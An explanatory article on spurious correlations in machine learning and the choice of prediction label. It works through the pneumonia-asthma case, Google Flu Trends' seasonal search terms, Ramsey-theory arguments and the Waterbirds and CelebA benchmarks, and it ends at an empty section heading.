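# Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning and the Choice of What a Model Predicts

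## What makes a learned pattern spurious

In machine learning, a correlation between a model's input and the quantity it predicts is spurious if the model's designers do not want the model to rely on it. For instance, most pictures of cows show them on grass and most pictures of camels show them on sand, so a model that sorts these pictures can do well by using the colour of the ground, but can then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for an association that is not causal. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and still performs well on data like the training data.

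Relying on such a pattern can go wrong in two ways. The pattern may vanish when conditions change, or it may hold while the model predicts the wrong thing, because the quantity in the records is not the one the designers care about. Both problems arise from the ordinary way of training a model.

### Training, testing and scoring

Supervised learning, the method behind most predictive models, starts from a table of past cases. Each row lists a case's features, which are the recorded facts the model may use, and its label, which is the recorded quantity it has to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) analyses one such table, which covers 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood-test results and a history of asthma. The label is whether the patient died, and 1,542 patients did.

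The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns each patient's features into a prediction, such as a 20% chance of death. A loss function turns the distance between the prediction and the label into a penalty. With squared loss, the penalty for a prediction of 0.2 is 0.04 if the patient lived (label 0) and 0.64 if the patient died (label 1). Training adjusts the numbers in the formula to make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible. A feature gets weight if it lowers that average, whatever the reason for its connection with the label.

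A flexible enough formula could memorise its examples, so developers hold back some rows and test the finished model on those. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. A held-out test can detect memorisation, but it cannot detect a spurious pattern that runs through the whole table, because both parts come from the same source.

Developers report the result in several ways, including AUC and calibration. A model's AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive case (here, a death) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted values match actual values at each score. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will die. Halving all of that model's predictions would ruin its calibration without changing its AUC. Both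 measures compare predictions with the label, so neither can show that the label was the wrong thing to predict.

### Where misleading associations come from

Some associations arise by chance. In all sixteen US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the result of one Washington Redskins football game before the election matched whether the incumbent party kept the White House. The pattern failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. Anyone who searches thousands of features for a fit with a few dozen labels will find some associations like this, and a larger sample eliminates them.

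A common cause produces associations that a larger sample will not remove. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the phase of the moon, which affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Medical examples can be more serious. A model of cardiovascular risk built on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders gives one woman who smokes an 11% risk over five years if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is surely no reason to take her off the medication. Past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, probably both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk.

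Selection into a dataset can create an association between otherwise unrelated variables. During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers built infection models from data that volunteers entered in phone apps. Suppose, as van Geloven and colleagues do, that people who exercised little and people with symptoms were both more likely to use such an app. App users who exercised more would then be more likely to have joined because of symptoms. Exercise would therefore be associated with infection among app users, even if it had no effect on infection.

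The best-known example of an association that arises from treatment comes from a mid-1990s project, recounted by Caruana and colleagues, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

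The project's neural network was its most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by dropping the feature, but they couldn't see whether the network had learned other patterns like it. In logistic regression they could find the asthma weight and change it by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on one of the old datasets. It had the best AUC of the five methods they compared, 0.857, and it too learned the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect have the same explanation.

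### When the link breaks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A small worked example shows why training does not protect against it.

Suppose a label takes two values equally often. Feature A matches the label 90% of the time, in training and everywhere else. Feature B matches it 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time once the model is in use. Suppose also that the two features are independent given the label, so B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong. The best way to combine them in training is then to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A contributes ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.2, towards the value it indicates, and B contributes ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9. B outweighs A whenever they disagree, so the model always predicts the value B indicates,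 and its accuracy falls from 95% in training to 50% in use.

| Cases | Share in training | Model correct in training | Share in use | Model correct in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B agree | 86% | 99.4% | 50% | 90% |
| A and B disagree | 14% | 68% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The model is also poorly calibrated in use. When A and B disagree, it gives its answers 68% confidence, which matched its accuracy in training, but in use it gets nine out of ten of these cases wrong. A model built on A alone would have scored 90% in both settings, but it would have scored lower than this model on the training data and on a held-out test drawn from the same data.

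A million more examples of the same kind would only make the estimated weights of 2.2 and 2.9 more precise. But if more than one in nine of the training examples came from the conditions of use, B would match the label less than 90% of the time overall, A would get the larger weight, and accuracy in use would be 90%. So a fairly small amount of data from the conditions of use can correct the model, provided that somebody knows which conditions to sample.

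### When the label misses the intended outcome

Suppose that every link holds permanently, but the label Y differs slightly from the outcome the designers want to know, Y∗. In the pneumonia case, Y is whether the patient died under the care they actually received, and Y∗ is whether the patient would have died if treated at home.

What a model learns under squared loss follows from a short calculation. Write m(X) for E[Y|X], the average label among cases with features X. For any model f,

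E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The cross term drops out because Y − m(X) averages zero at every X. The first term on the right does not depend on the model, and the second is smallest, at zero, when f equals m. So the best possible predictor is E[Y|X]. Since Y is the same thing as Y∗ + (Y − Y∗), and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

E[Y|X] = E[Y∗|X] + E[Y − Y∗|X].

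The model learns the intended outcome plus whatever the features reveal about the gap between label and intended outcome. (For yes-or-no labels the other common loss, log loss, leads to the same predictor.)

The effect of the gap depends on its form. If it is noise that averages zero at every X, the last term vanishes and the noise averages out with enough data. If it is the same for everyone, it shifts all predictions equally and doesn't change their ranking. The gap does damage when it varies with the features, because a feature can then get weight for predicting the gap even if it has no bearing on Y∗. Asthma is a worse case because it raises the risk of death at home, but intensive care reduced recorded deaths so much that the sum had the wrong sign. When the gap differs systematically between groups of people, the fairness literature calls this label bias.

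More data of the same kind brings the model closer to E[Y|X], which includes the gap. The held-out test doesn't reveal the gap, because its labels have it too. On that test, a model that returned exactly what the designers wanted, E[Y∗|X], would have a higher mean squared error than one that returned E[Y|X], by the average square of the gap.

One of the two problems can also lead to the other. The asthma pattern held as long as doctors sent asthmatics to intensive care. If a hospital had acted on the model and kept them out, the pattern would have broken, because the treatment that produced it would have stopped.

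### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, treats the pneumonia case as an instance of a general problem. The doctors wanted to know the risk of death other things being equal, with all patients getting the same care, but no hospital has records of that. Tal calls this mismatch between the desired target and the recorded outcome target specification bias. He distinguishes it from faulty tests and records, and there is no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths in this case. He also distinguishes it from the use of a proxy label, where a different kind of outcome stands in for an unrecorded one, such as the cost of care for the severity of illness. A designer can look for a better proxy, but no choice of label fully removes target specification bias, because it takes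 assumptions to infer what would have happened under other conditions from records of what did happen.

Which care should count as "the same" depends on the decision being made, and Tal allows for a separate prediction under each available treatment. Developers of current models tend not to address this question. British general practitioners use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to decide whether to prescribe statins. Van Geloven and colleagues note that its developers ignored the statins that patients in the data began taking during those ten years. Someone may be rated low-risk because similar people started taking statins, and a low score of that kind is a poor reason to withhold them.

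After a cardiac arrest, the outcome a model is meant to predict may never be observed. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another terminal event such as organ failure occurred, before anyone could see whether the brain would recover. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that if such patients are all recorded as bad outcomes, a model can link whatever leads doctors to withdraw treatment with poor recovery. Recording them this way assumes that the doctors' decisions were correct, which makes little sense if the model is meant to improve on those decisions.

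Shen and colleagues used expert opinion instead. For each uncertain case, three to five clinicians estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive. Models with similar AUC on the patients with known outcomes differed substantially in their probabilities, both for those patients and for the uncertain ones. Bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts generally reduced its accuracy on the known cases. The experts may be wrong, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a model is right. But a developer who looked only at AUC on the known cases would have missed the differences between the models.

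Where some people went untreated, the standard solution is to train only on their cases. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write the target as E[Y(0)|X], the expected outcome without the intervention, rather than E[Y|X], the expected outcome under past decisions. Training on untreated cases can estimate this target if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded features, who got treated must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. People with every combination of those features must also have had some chance of going untreated.

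Either condition can fail. Van Geloven and colleagues observe that restricting the New Zealand data to patients off medication would still give the woman in their example a risk of around 8%, because their histories differ from those of patients on it. If nearly every asthmatic with pneumonia went to hospital, the data would include hardly any who didn't, leaving too few to train on.

Analysts now give much of this work to language models, and Zhang and Coston tested whether the models correct for past decisions without being asked. They had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write prediction code for problems in child welfare, healthcare and employment. With no hint in the prompt, the six models tested in August 2026 made the correction in none of the child-welfare or healthcare answers and in 20% of the employment answers. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of the child-welfare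 answers, 2% of the healthcare answers and 78% of the employment answers. When the prompt plainly described how the intervention affects outcomes, the newer models answered correctly 448 times out of 450, but the older models did so only between 51% and 57% of the time.

So the newer models mostly contain the relevant knowledge but do not apply it without a cue. In 57% of their unprompted child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem and then wrote code that did not account for it. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on the employment data because those data are famous in the causal inference literature. The 2% for healthcare is probably less alarming than it looks, since under 1% of the patients in that dataset had received the intervention and the omission would barely change the average prediction. The omission would matter more in child welfare, where screening decisions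 affect a much larger share of the records.

### Causation and the designers' intent

Few machine-learning researchers define spurious correlations by causation. Bell and Wang searched for papers on "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and classified 287 of them by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation. A paper could fall into several categories. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data. Other reasons were that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it is harmful (80, 28%), and that a human doing the same task would not use it (53, 18%). Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and seems to be "in the eye of the beholder".

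A count of reasons shows only how researchers talk, and they could all be talking loosely, but the causal definition also does badly on actual cases. It rejects night brightness as a predictor of tides because brightness does not cause them, though someone without a tide table could use it to predict them reasonably well. With asthma, the definition makes the opposite error. On the popular view of causation that Bell and Wang cite, a link is causal if changing one variable changes the other. If a pneumonia patient without asthma had instead had a history of it, doctors would have sent that patient to intensive care, and the risk of death would have fallen. The link between asthma and lower risk is therefore causal, by way of the treatment, but an admissions model should not use it.

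The association is also not a defect for every user. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, remarks that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under existing care, and the model predicts that correctly. Bell and Wang are right that the verdict changes with the purpose, even when the data, the model and the association stay the same.

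Designers choose the intended outcome and the conditions in which the model will work, but once they have chosen, whether a feature helps is a matter of fact. "Eye of the beholder" therefore still goes too far. Whatever the designers expect or intend, feature B in the worked example matches the label half the time in use, and an asthmatic with pneumonia is not safe at home. Bell and Wang come close to saying this when they complain that researchers seldom specify which new conditions a correlation should hold under. No correlation holds under all conceivable conditions, so saying that one "generalises" means little without specifying the conditions.

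Causal knowledge is still useful for predicting when a correlation will fail. The asthma link depends on an admissions policy, so it will fail when the policy changes. A person has to know how the link arises to predict that failure, because statistics on past patients, however many, would not reveal it.

### Defining a good employee

Designers express their intent chiefly through the label, and choosing one is difficult. Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a practical goal into a quantity to predict. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the difficulty to the US commission that enforces employment-discrimination law. Employers want software that finds "good" applicants, but the software needs a measurable definition of "good", and reasonable people will disagree about which of the many possible definitions to use. The choice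 may also change how much the software affects groups that the law protects. The testimony drew on their law-review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016).

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, illustrate the choice of what a model predicts with a hypothetical employer that wants personable sales staff. Because that quality is hard to specify or measure, and sales figures may be easier to monitor, the firm might define a good employee as one with high predicted sales.

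The gap equation applies directly. Suppose the firm has always given its richest territories to graduates of one college, a detail that is not in the paper. Sales then reflect both ability and territory, and because the college predicts territory, the model gives that college's graduates higher scores. If the firm keeps assigning territories this way, the pattern will persist, and the model will keep forecasting sales accurately while misestimating applicants' ability.

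Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of label can put one group at a disadvantage. The quality the employer picks may be unevenly spread across the population, the records may measure it less accurately for some groups, or the available features may predict it less well for some groups. An employer may be able to defend choosing an unevenly spread quality as a business need, but Passi and Barocas add that another label might serve the business equally well with less effect on the disadvantaged group. Inaccurate measurement is harder to spot, because the employer will normally test the model on records labelled in the same way as the training data. Passi and Barocas write that there is then no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

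They also spent six months with a corporate data science team on a car loan project and found that the people involved kept renegotiating what to predict, rarely with fairness explicitly in mind. So a firm should not count on someone raising the problem unprompted. The firm in the example would need a second record of performance, without the first one's flaw, to find out whether its model had learned about territories or about selling. Sales figures from a year in which it assigned territories at random would work.

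## Google Flu Trends: search terms that tracked winter

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from a network of doctors and takes one to two weeks to publish the official figures, which give the share of visits that involve flu-like illness. Google's estimates took about a day. They matched the official figures closely at first, but they underestimated the 2009 pandemic and were too high for two years starting in 2011.

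### How the system chose its searches

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. Google took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches by week and place. The label was the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in each of nine regions. The CDC gave no figures outside the flu season, which left 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, or 1,152 region-weeks.

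The researchers tested every search term separately in every region, which meant fitting 450 million small models. They fitted each model on three-quarters of the weeks, measured how well its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures in the remaining quarter, and repeated this with each quarter held out in turn. They ranked the terms by their average correlation, without using any information about which searches had to do with flu. They then added the top terms together and found that using 45 gave the best fit on held-out weeks. The final model had a single predictor, the combined share of those 45 searches.

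The model's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures over the weeks used to build it. On 42 later weeks held out from every earlier step, the mean correlation was 0.97.

The researchers classified all 45 terms as being about flu or related illnesses and remedies. Of the next 55 terms in the ranking, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high school basketball, and those 19 made up more than half of the group's search volume. The fit dropped steeply when the researchers added "Oscar nominations", which ranked 81st.

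### The pandemic and the overestimates

The H1N1 pandemic reached the United States in the spring of 2009, when the flu season is normally ending. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the original model with an updated one that Google released in September 2009. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Google and the fourth at the CDC.

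| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: typical error | Updated model: correlation | Updated model: typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 2003 to March 2009 | 0.91 | 0.6 points | 0.94 | 0.5 points |
| March to Aug 2009 (first wave) | 0.29 | 0.8 points | 0.95 | 0.1 points |
| Aug to Dec 2009 (second wave) | 0.92 | 2.3 points | 0.99 | 0.7 points |

The errors are root mean square errors, in percentage points of doctor visits. In the first wave, the original model's estimates mostly failed to follow the level of illness. In the second, they rose and fell at the right times but were far too low, an error that does not affect the correlation because correlation does not depend on scale. Over the whole pandemic, the estimates were too low by 1.4 points on average, more than five times the model's average error in the six earlier seasons. These figures leave out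 two weeks in spring 2009 when heavy news coverage made searches erratic.

Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures throughout the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well short of them. Searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the original model's search volume, and only 14% of its terms contained the word "flu". Cook and colleagues suggest that people searched less about complications during the pandemic, and that people who fall ill in summer may use different words.

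The later errors were overestimates. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and three co-authors, reports that Google's estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in the next season, more than double the CDC's figure. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Lazer and his co-authors thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause of the errors than a media panic over flu, which many people had blamed. The errors lasted two years, longer than a panic would. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google had not published the model's 45 search terms,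 but searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely followed the model's errors.

### How strong a chance correlation can get

*The Parable of Google Flu* also blames the original method because it matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were likely to fit by accident. One can calculate how good an accidental fit should be.

Suppose that p search terms have nothing to do with the label, and that there are n independent observations. A single irrelevant term's correlation with the label will typically be around 1/√n, but the largest of p such correlations is roughly

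√(2 ln p / n).

This formula is the leading part of a result in Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), *Are Discoveries Spurious?*. It depends on the number of terms only through its logarithm, so the largest correlation from searching 50 million terms is only about 1.6 times the largest from searching a thousand. For p = 50 million, 2 ln p is about 35.5. The formula then gives a largest correlation of 0.53 with n = 128 weeks and 0.18 with n = 1,152 region-weeks.

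Both figures are slightly too high, and a correction term in the same result lowers them to about 0.50 and 0.17. For normally distributed data, the exact distribution in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives a value closer to 0.47 for the first. Overlap between search terms, such as "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu", does not raise the maximum. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a bound that holds for any set of explanatory variables, provided the label is independent noise.

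Google's reported correlation of 0.90 isn't quite comparable with the much smaller 0.18, because the 0.90 is for a sum of 45 search terms. Combining variables can greatly improve the fit even when they are irrelevant. In a simulation in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), the best combination of four irrelevant variables could correlate very highly with a variable independent of all of them. Fan and colleagues also describe a model of one gene's activity in 90 people, built from 25 predictors picked out of 47,292. Its correlation was 0.92, and they ask whether even that is better than chance.

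In a rough calculation for the flu model, the best 45 of 50 million irrelevant terms would each have a correlation of about 0.15 with the label over 1,152 independent observations. If the terms were otherwise unrelated to one another, their errors would partly cancel, and their sum would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the label.

So chance could explain much of a 0.90 fit on the data used for the search. The held-out quarters in the ranking do little to rule this out, because the researchers chose the terms that did best on them. But chance cannot explain the 0.97 correlation over the 42 weeks after March 2007, because terms that had matched only by accident until then should have had a correlation near zero in those weeks.

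### Why shared seasons explain more

The formula assumes independent observations, but weekly flu figures are far from independent, because a week of high flu activity usually follows another. The 128 weeks also cover only four winters, the last of them incomplete, and the nine regions went through the same winters.

By a standard approximation, n weeks are equivalent to about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) independent ones, where a and b are the correlations between each week's value and the previous week's in the two series. If we assume that a and b are both 0.95, which is plausible for a smooth seasonal curve, 128 weeks are equivalent to about seven. With so few independent weeks, the formula for the best chance correlation gives a value above 1, which is impossible. In practice, the best match among 50 million smooth but irrelevant series would be nearly perfect.

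Basketball searches matched flu because both depend on the time of year. The high school season, like flu, comes every winter, so the match was not an accident of the sample. Ginsberg and colleagues reasoned that a random search term is much less likely to match nine regions than one. Checking nine regions is a good safeguard against coincidence, but it doesn't exclude seasonal terms, because winter comes to all nine at about the same time.

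Seasonality also explains why the final test went so well. The 42 held-out weeks ran from March 2007 to May 2008 and covered one more ordinary winter, so a term that people searched for more every winter would have passed. The unrelated terms the researchers mentioned, basketball and the Oscars, are both tied to winter, whereas pure chance should have produced terms from every subject and season.

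The 45 chosen terms were still relevant to flu. Lazer and his co-authors call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", and the pandemic results support that description. Searches for bronchitis and pneumonia had followed flu through ordinary winters, but they no longer kept pace with it when it arrived at another time of year. Their account of how the terms were chosen is less accurate. They write that the developers removed seasonal terms like basketball by hand, but the original paper describes an automatic cut-off at the number of terms that gave the best fit. That cut-off could remove terms whose season differed a little from that of flu, but not terms whose season matched.

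### What the label rewarded

The choice of label made this outcome likely. The system had to predict the level of flu-like illness, and most of the variation in that level comes from the regular seasonal cycle. Suppose the usual seasonal curve accounts for 80% of the variance. A search term that follows the curve exactly then has a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the label, even if the term is unrelated to anything that makes one winter worse than another.

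Health officials already know that flu peaks in winter. They need an early-warning system to measure how much flu activity this week differs from normal for the time of year. If the label had been that difference, a search term that only tracked winter would have scored about zero. Normal levels for each week would have been hard to estimate from only four winters of data, and the reported correlations would surely have been lower, but they would have measured something officials could use.

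The problem was worse because the CDC supplied no figures outside flu season, so the ranking did not penalize terms that tracked flu poorly in summer. When Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, it included data from April to September of that year, and the choice of terms changed. The updated model had about 160 terms, 72% of which contained the word "flu", and terms about flu complications fell from 42% of search volume to 6%. Its correlation of 0.95 in the first wave means little, since it had trained on that wave. The 0.99 correlation in the second wave is better evidence, because most of those weeks came after its training data ended.

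Even a perfect prediction of this label would not measure flu, because the CDC figure depends on how many people are ill, how many of them see a doctor, and how many other patients visit. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms were quicker to seek care in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure without any extra infections.

### The argument from Ramsey theory

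Some critics of big data claim more broadly that any sufficiently large database must be full of meaningless patterns. Calude and Longo (2016) argue for this mathematically in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*. They were responding to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and science can do without theories.

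The argument begins with van der Waerden's theorem. The string 01100110 contains no three identical digits at equal spacing, but adding a ninth digit always creates such a trio. A 0 completes one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 completes one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain such a trio. In general, for any number of symbols and any k, every sufficiently long string contains k equally spaced copies of the same symbol.

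Ramsey's theorem gives a similar guarantee for relations between things. Among any six people, there are either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. If Ann is one of the six, she must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. Suppose she knows three. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know one another. Otherwise, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning works if Ann is a stranger to the three. In larger groups, larger patterns become unavoidable, whatever the data are about.

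Calude and Longo then call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They point out that nearly all long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much, and conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in big data are spurious.

The theorems are correct, but the conclusion assumes that every possible database is equally likely. The paper's own example of file compression is evidence against that assumption. Good compression software shrinks files to about 86% of their length on average, while the chance that a random string of 2,048 digits could shrink that much is below one in 10⁸², so the files people store are very unlike random strings. The sizes involved also make the theorem hard to use in practice. The best proven bound on the length that guarantees k equally spaced digits is a tower of exponentials, and even the much smaller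 bound that mathematicians conjecture, 2 to the power k², is about 10³⁰ for k = 10.

Held-out data limit the argument further, because the theorems guarantee that some pattern exists somewhere, but not that a particular pattern found in one part of the data will continue in another. In a random string of 0s and 1s, a run of matching digits at evenly spaced positions continues to the next position only half the time. A model that relies on such patterns will therefore fail its first test on fresh data. The argument regains some force when developers test many models on the same held-out data and keep the best one, because the held-out data then become part of the search. Google did not use its 42 final weeks this way, and its model passed the test on them. The model's problems came from the subject of the data, winters and search habits, which Ramsey theory does not address.

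Ramsey theory can also be used more modestly, to calculate how much pattern is unavoidable. In *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2019) use a 1959 formula by Goodman for the minimum number of trios whose members are all linked or all unlinked. For six people the minimum is two of the 20 trios, and for large groups it approaches a quarter of all trios. They treat only an excess over this minimum as potentially meaningful. But tossing a coin for every link would also produce about a quarter on average, so an excess shows that the links differ from coin tosses, but not whether they reflect flu or winter.

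### Recalibration and recent official counts

*The Parable of Google Flu* compares Google's estimates with a simple forecast based on the CDC's own figures from a few weeks earlier and the time of year. Over the test period, Google's mean absolute error was 0.486, while the simple forecast's was 0.311. Even three-week-old CDC data did better than Google's estimates. Google's high correlation with the official figures had concealed this, because old official figures also correlate highly with new ones.

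Combining the two gave the best results. A model that used Google's estimates, recent CDC figures, the season and Google's own recent errors had a mean absolute error of 0.232, less than half the error of Google's estimates alone and about a quarter below that of the plain forecast. The searches therefore contained information that the official counts lacked.

Recent errors help correct new estimates because they persist. If Google's estimate was too high last week, it was probably too high this week. When a model has been running 50% above the official figures, forecasters can divide its next estimate by 1.5, even if they don't know why it runs high. But Google left its 2009 model in place throughout the two years of overestimates. Recalibration has to wait for official figures, so it would be least useful in the first week or two of a new pandemic, when early estimates matter most.

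Google changed the model again in October 2013. "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", by Lazer and his co-authors, evaluated it over the following season. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to three other researchers, the same group wrote that the problems of Google Flu Trends were not inherent to big data.

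## Bird photographs: a classifier that reads the background

Researchers studying Google Flu Trends had to work out afterwards how far the search terms had tracked winter rather than flu. With Waterbirds, a dataset of altered bird photographs, researchers can measure this kind of error directly, because its makers set the strength of the spurious correlation and could remove it for testing. Many researchers now use it as a benchmark for methods meant to make models rely less on shortcuts.

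### How the dataset works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing image collections. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for all other birds. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background.

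| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(These counts come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their text attaches the numbers to the wrong groups, but Sagawa and colleagues' figure of 56 waterbirds on land settles the order.)

A rule that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. It would do equally well on a held-out test with the same mix of images. If half the birds of each kind appeared on land and half on water, it would score 50%, because it misclassifies every bird whose background doesn't match its kind.

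The test set is balanced in this way, so it has enough images in the rare groups to measure accuracy on each group separately. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. The model's overall accuracy cannot fall below this number, whatever the mix of the four groups. This limit does not apply to conditions outside those groups, such as birds photographed in a desert.

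Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network for images, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their shares of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by just half a percentage point. The problem was not visible in the training accuracy either, because the network classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which it had presumably memorised.

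### Hair colour and gender

The same thing happens with photographs of people. Sagawa and colleagues used 162,770 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset to train a network to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the faces belong to blond men. With ordinary training, the network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 41.1%.

Gender is a less reliable shortcut than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. About 44% of the faces are of dark-haired women, 14% of blond women, 41% of dark-haired men and 1% of blond men. A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time, while calling everyone dark-haired would be right 85% of the time. But only about one man in fifty is blond, so a network that treats a male face as strong evidence against blond hair will rarely make a training error as a result.

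Spurious correlations matter for fairness because a model can be 95% accurate overall and still be wrong about most members of a particular group of people. This could happen without label bias, even if every hair-colour label were correct.

### Why training favours the easy feature

The log-odds calculation in the first section does not fully explain what happens with Waterbirds. In that calculation, the unreliable feature got more weight because it matched the training labels more often than the reliable one did. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label, while the background matches the label only 95% of the time. A model that could identify both the species and the background without error would give the background no weight.

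Whether a network relies on a feature therefore depends on how easily it can extract the feature as well as how predictive the feature is. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple patterns even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to their adjustable numbers, or weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If using a pattern lowers the loss right away, the network starts learning it earlier than patterns that take longer to help.

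*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this head start can be decisive. In the paper's setting, each example is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in most examples, and the rest are noise.

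The XOR rule is always right, but it is hard to find by small steps. The first and second numbers each match the label only half the time, so a network gains almost nothing until it combines them. The third number helps from the beginning. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that its influence in a two-layer network grows exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with a wide margin. With little loss left to reduce, learning slows down before the network has learned the XOR rule. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% where it fails. This happens even with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

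The proof requires the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence. It is more encouraging, because the network seems to learn the XOR rule eventually, though it also keeps the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds show a similar order of events. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would get. After 300 passes, the network's worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%.

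### Penalties and excess parameters

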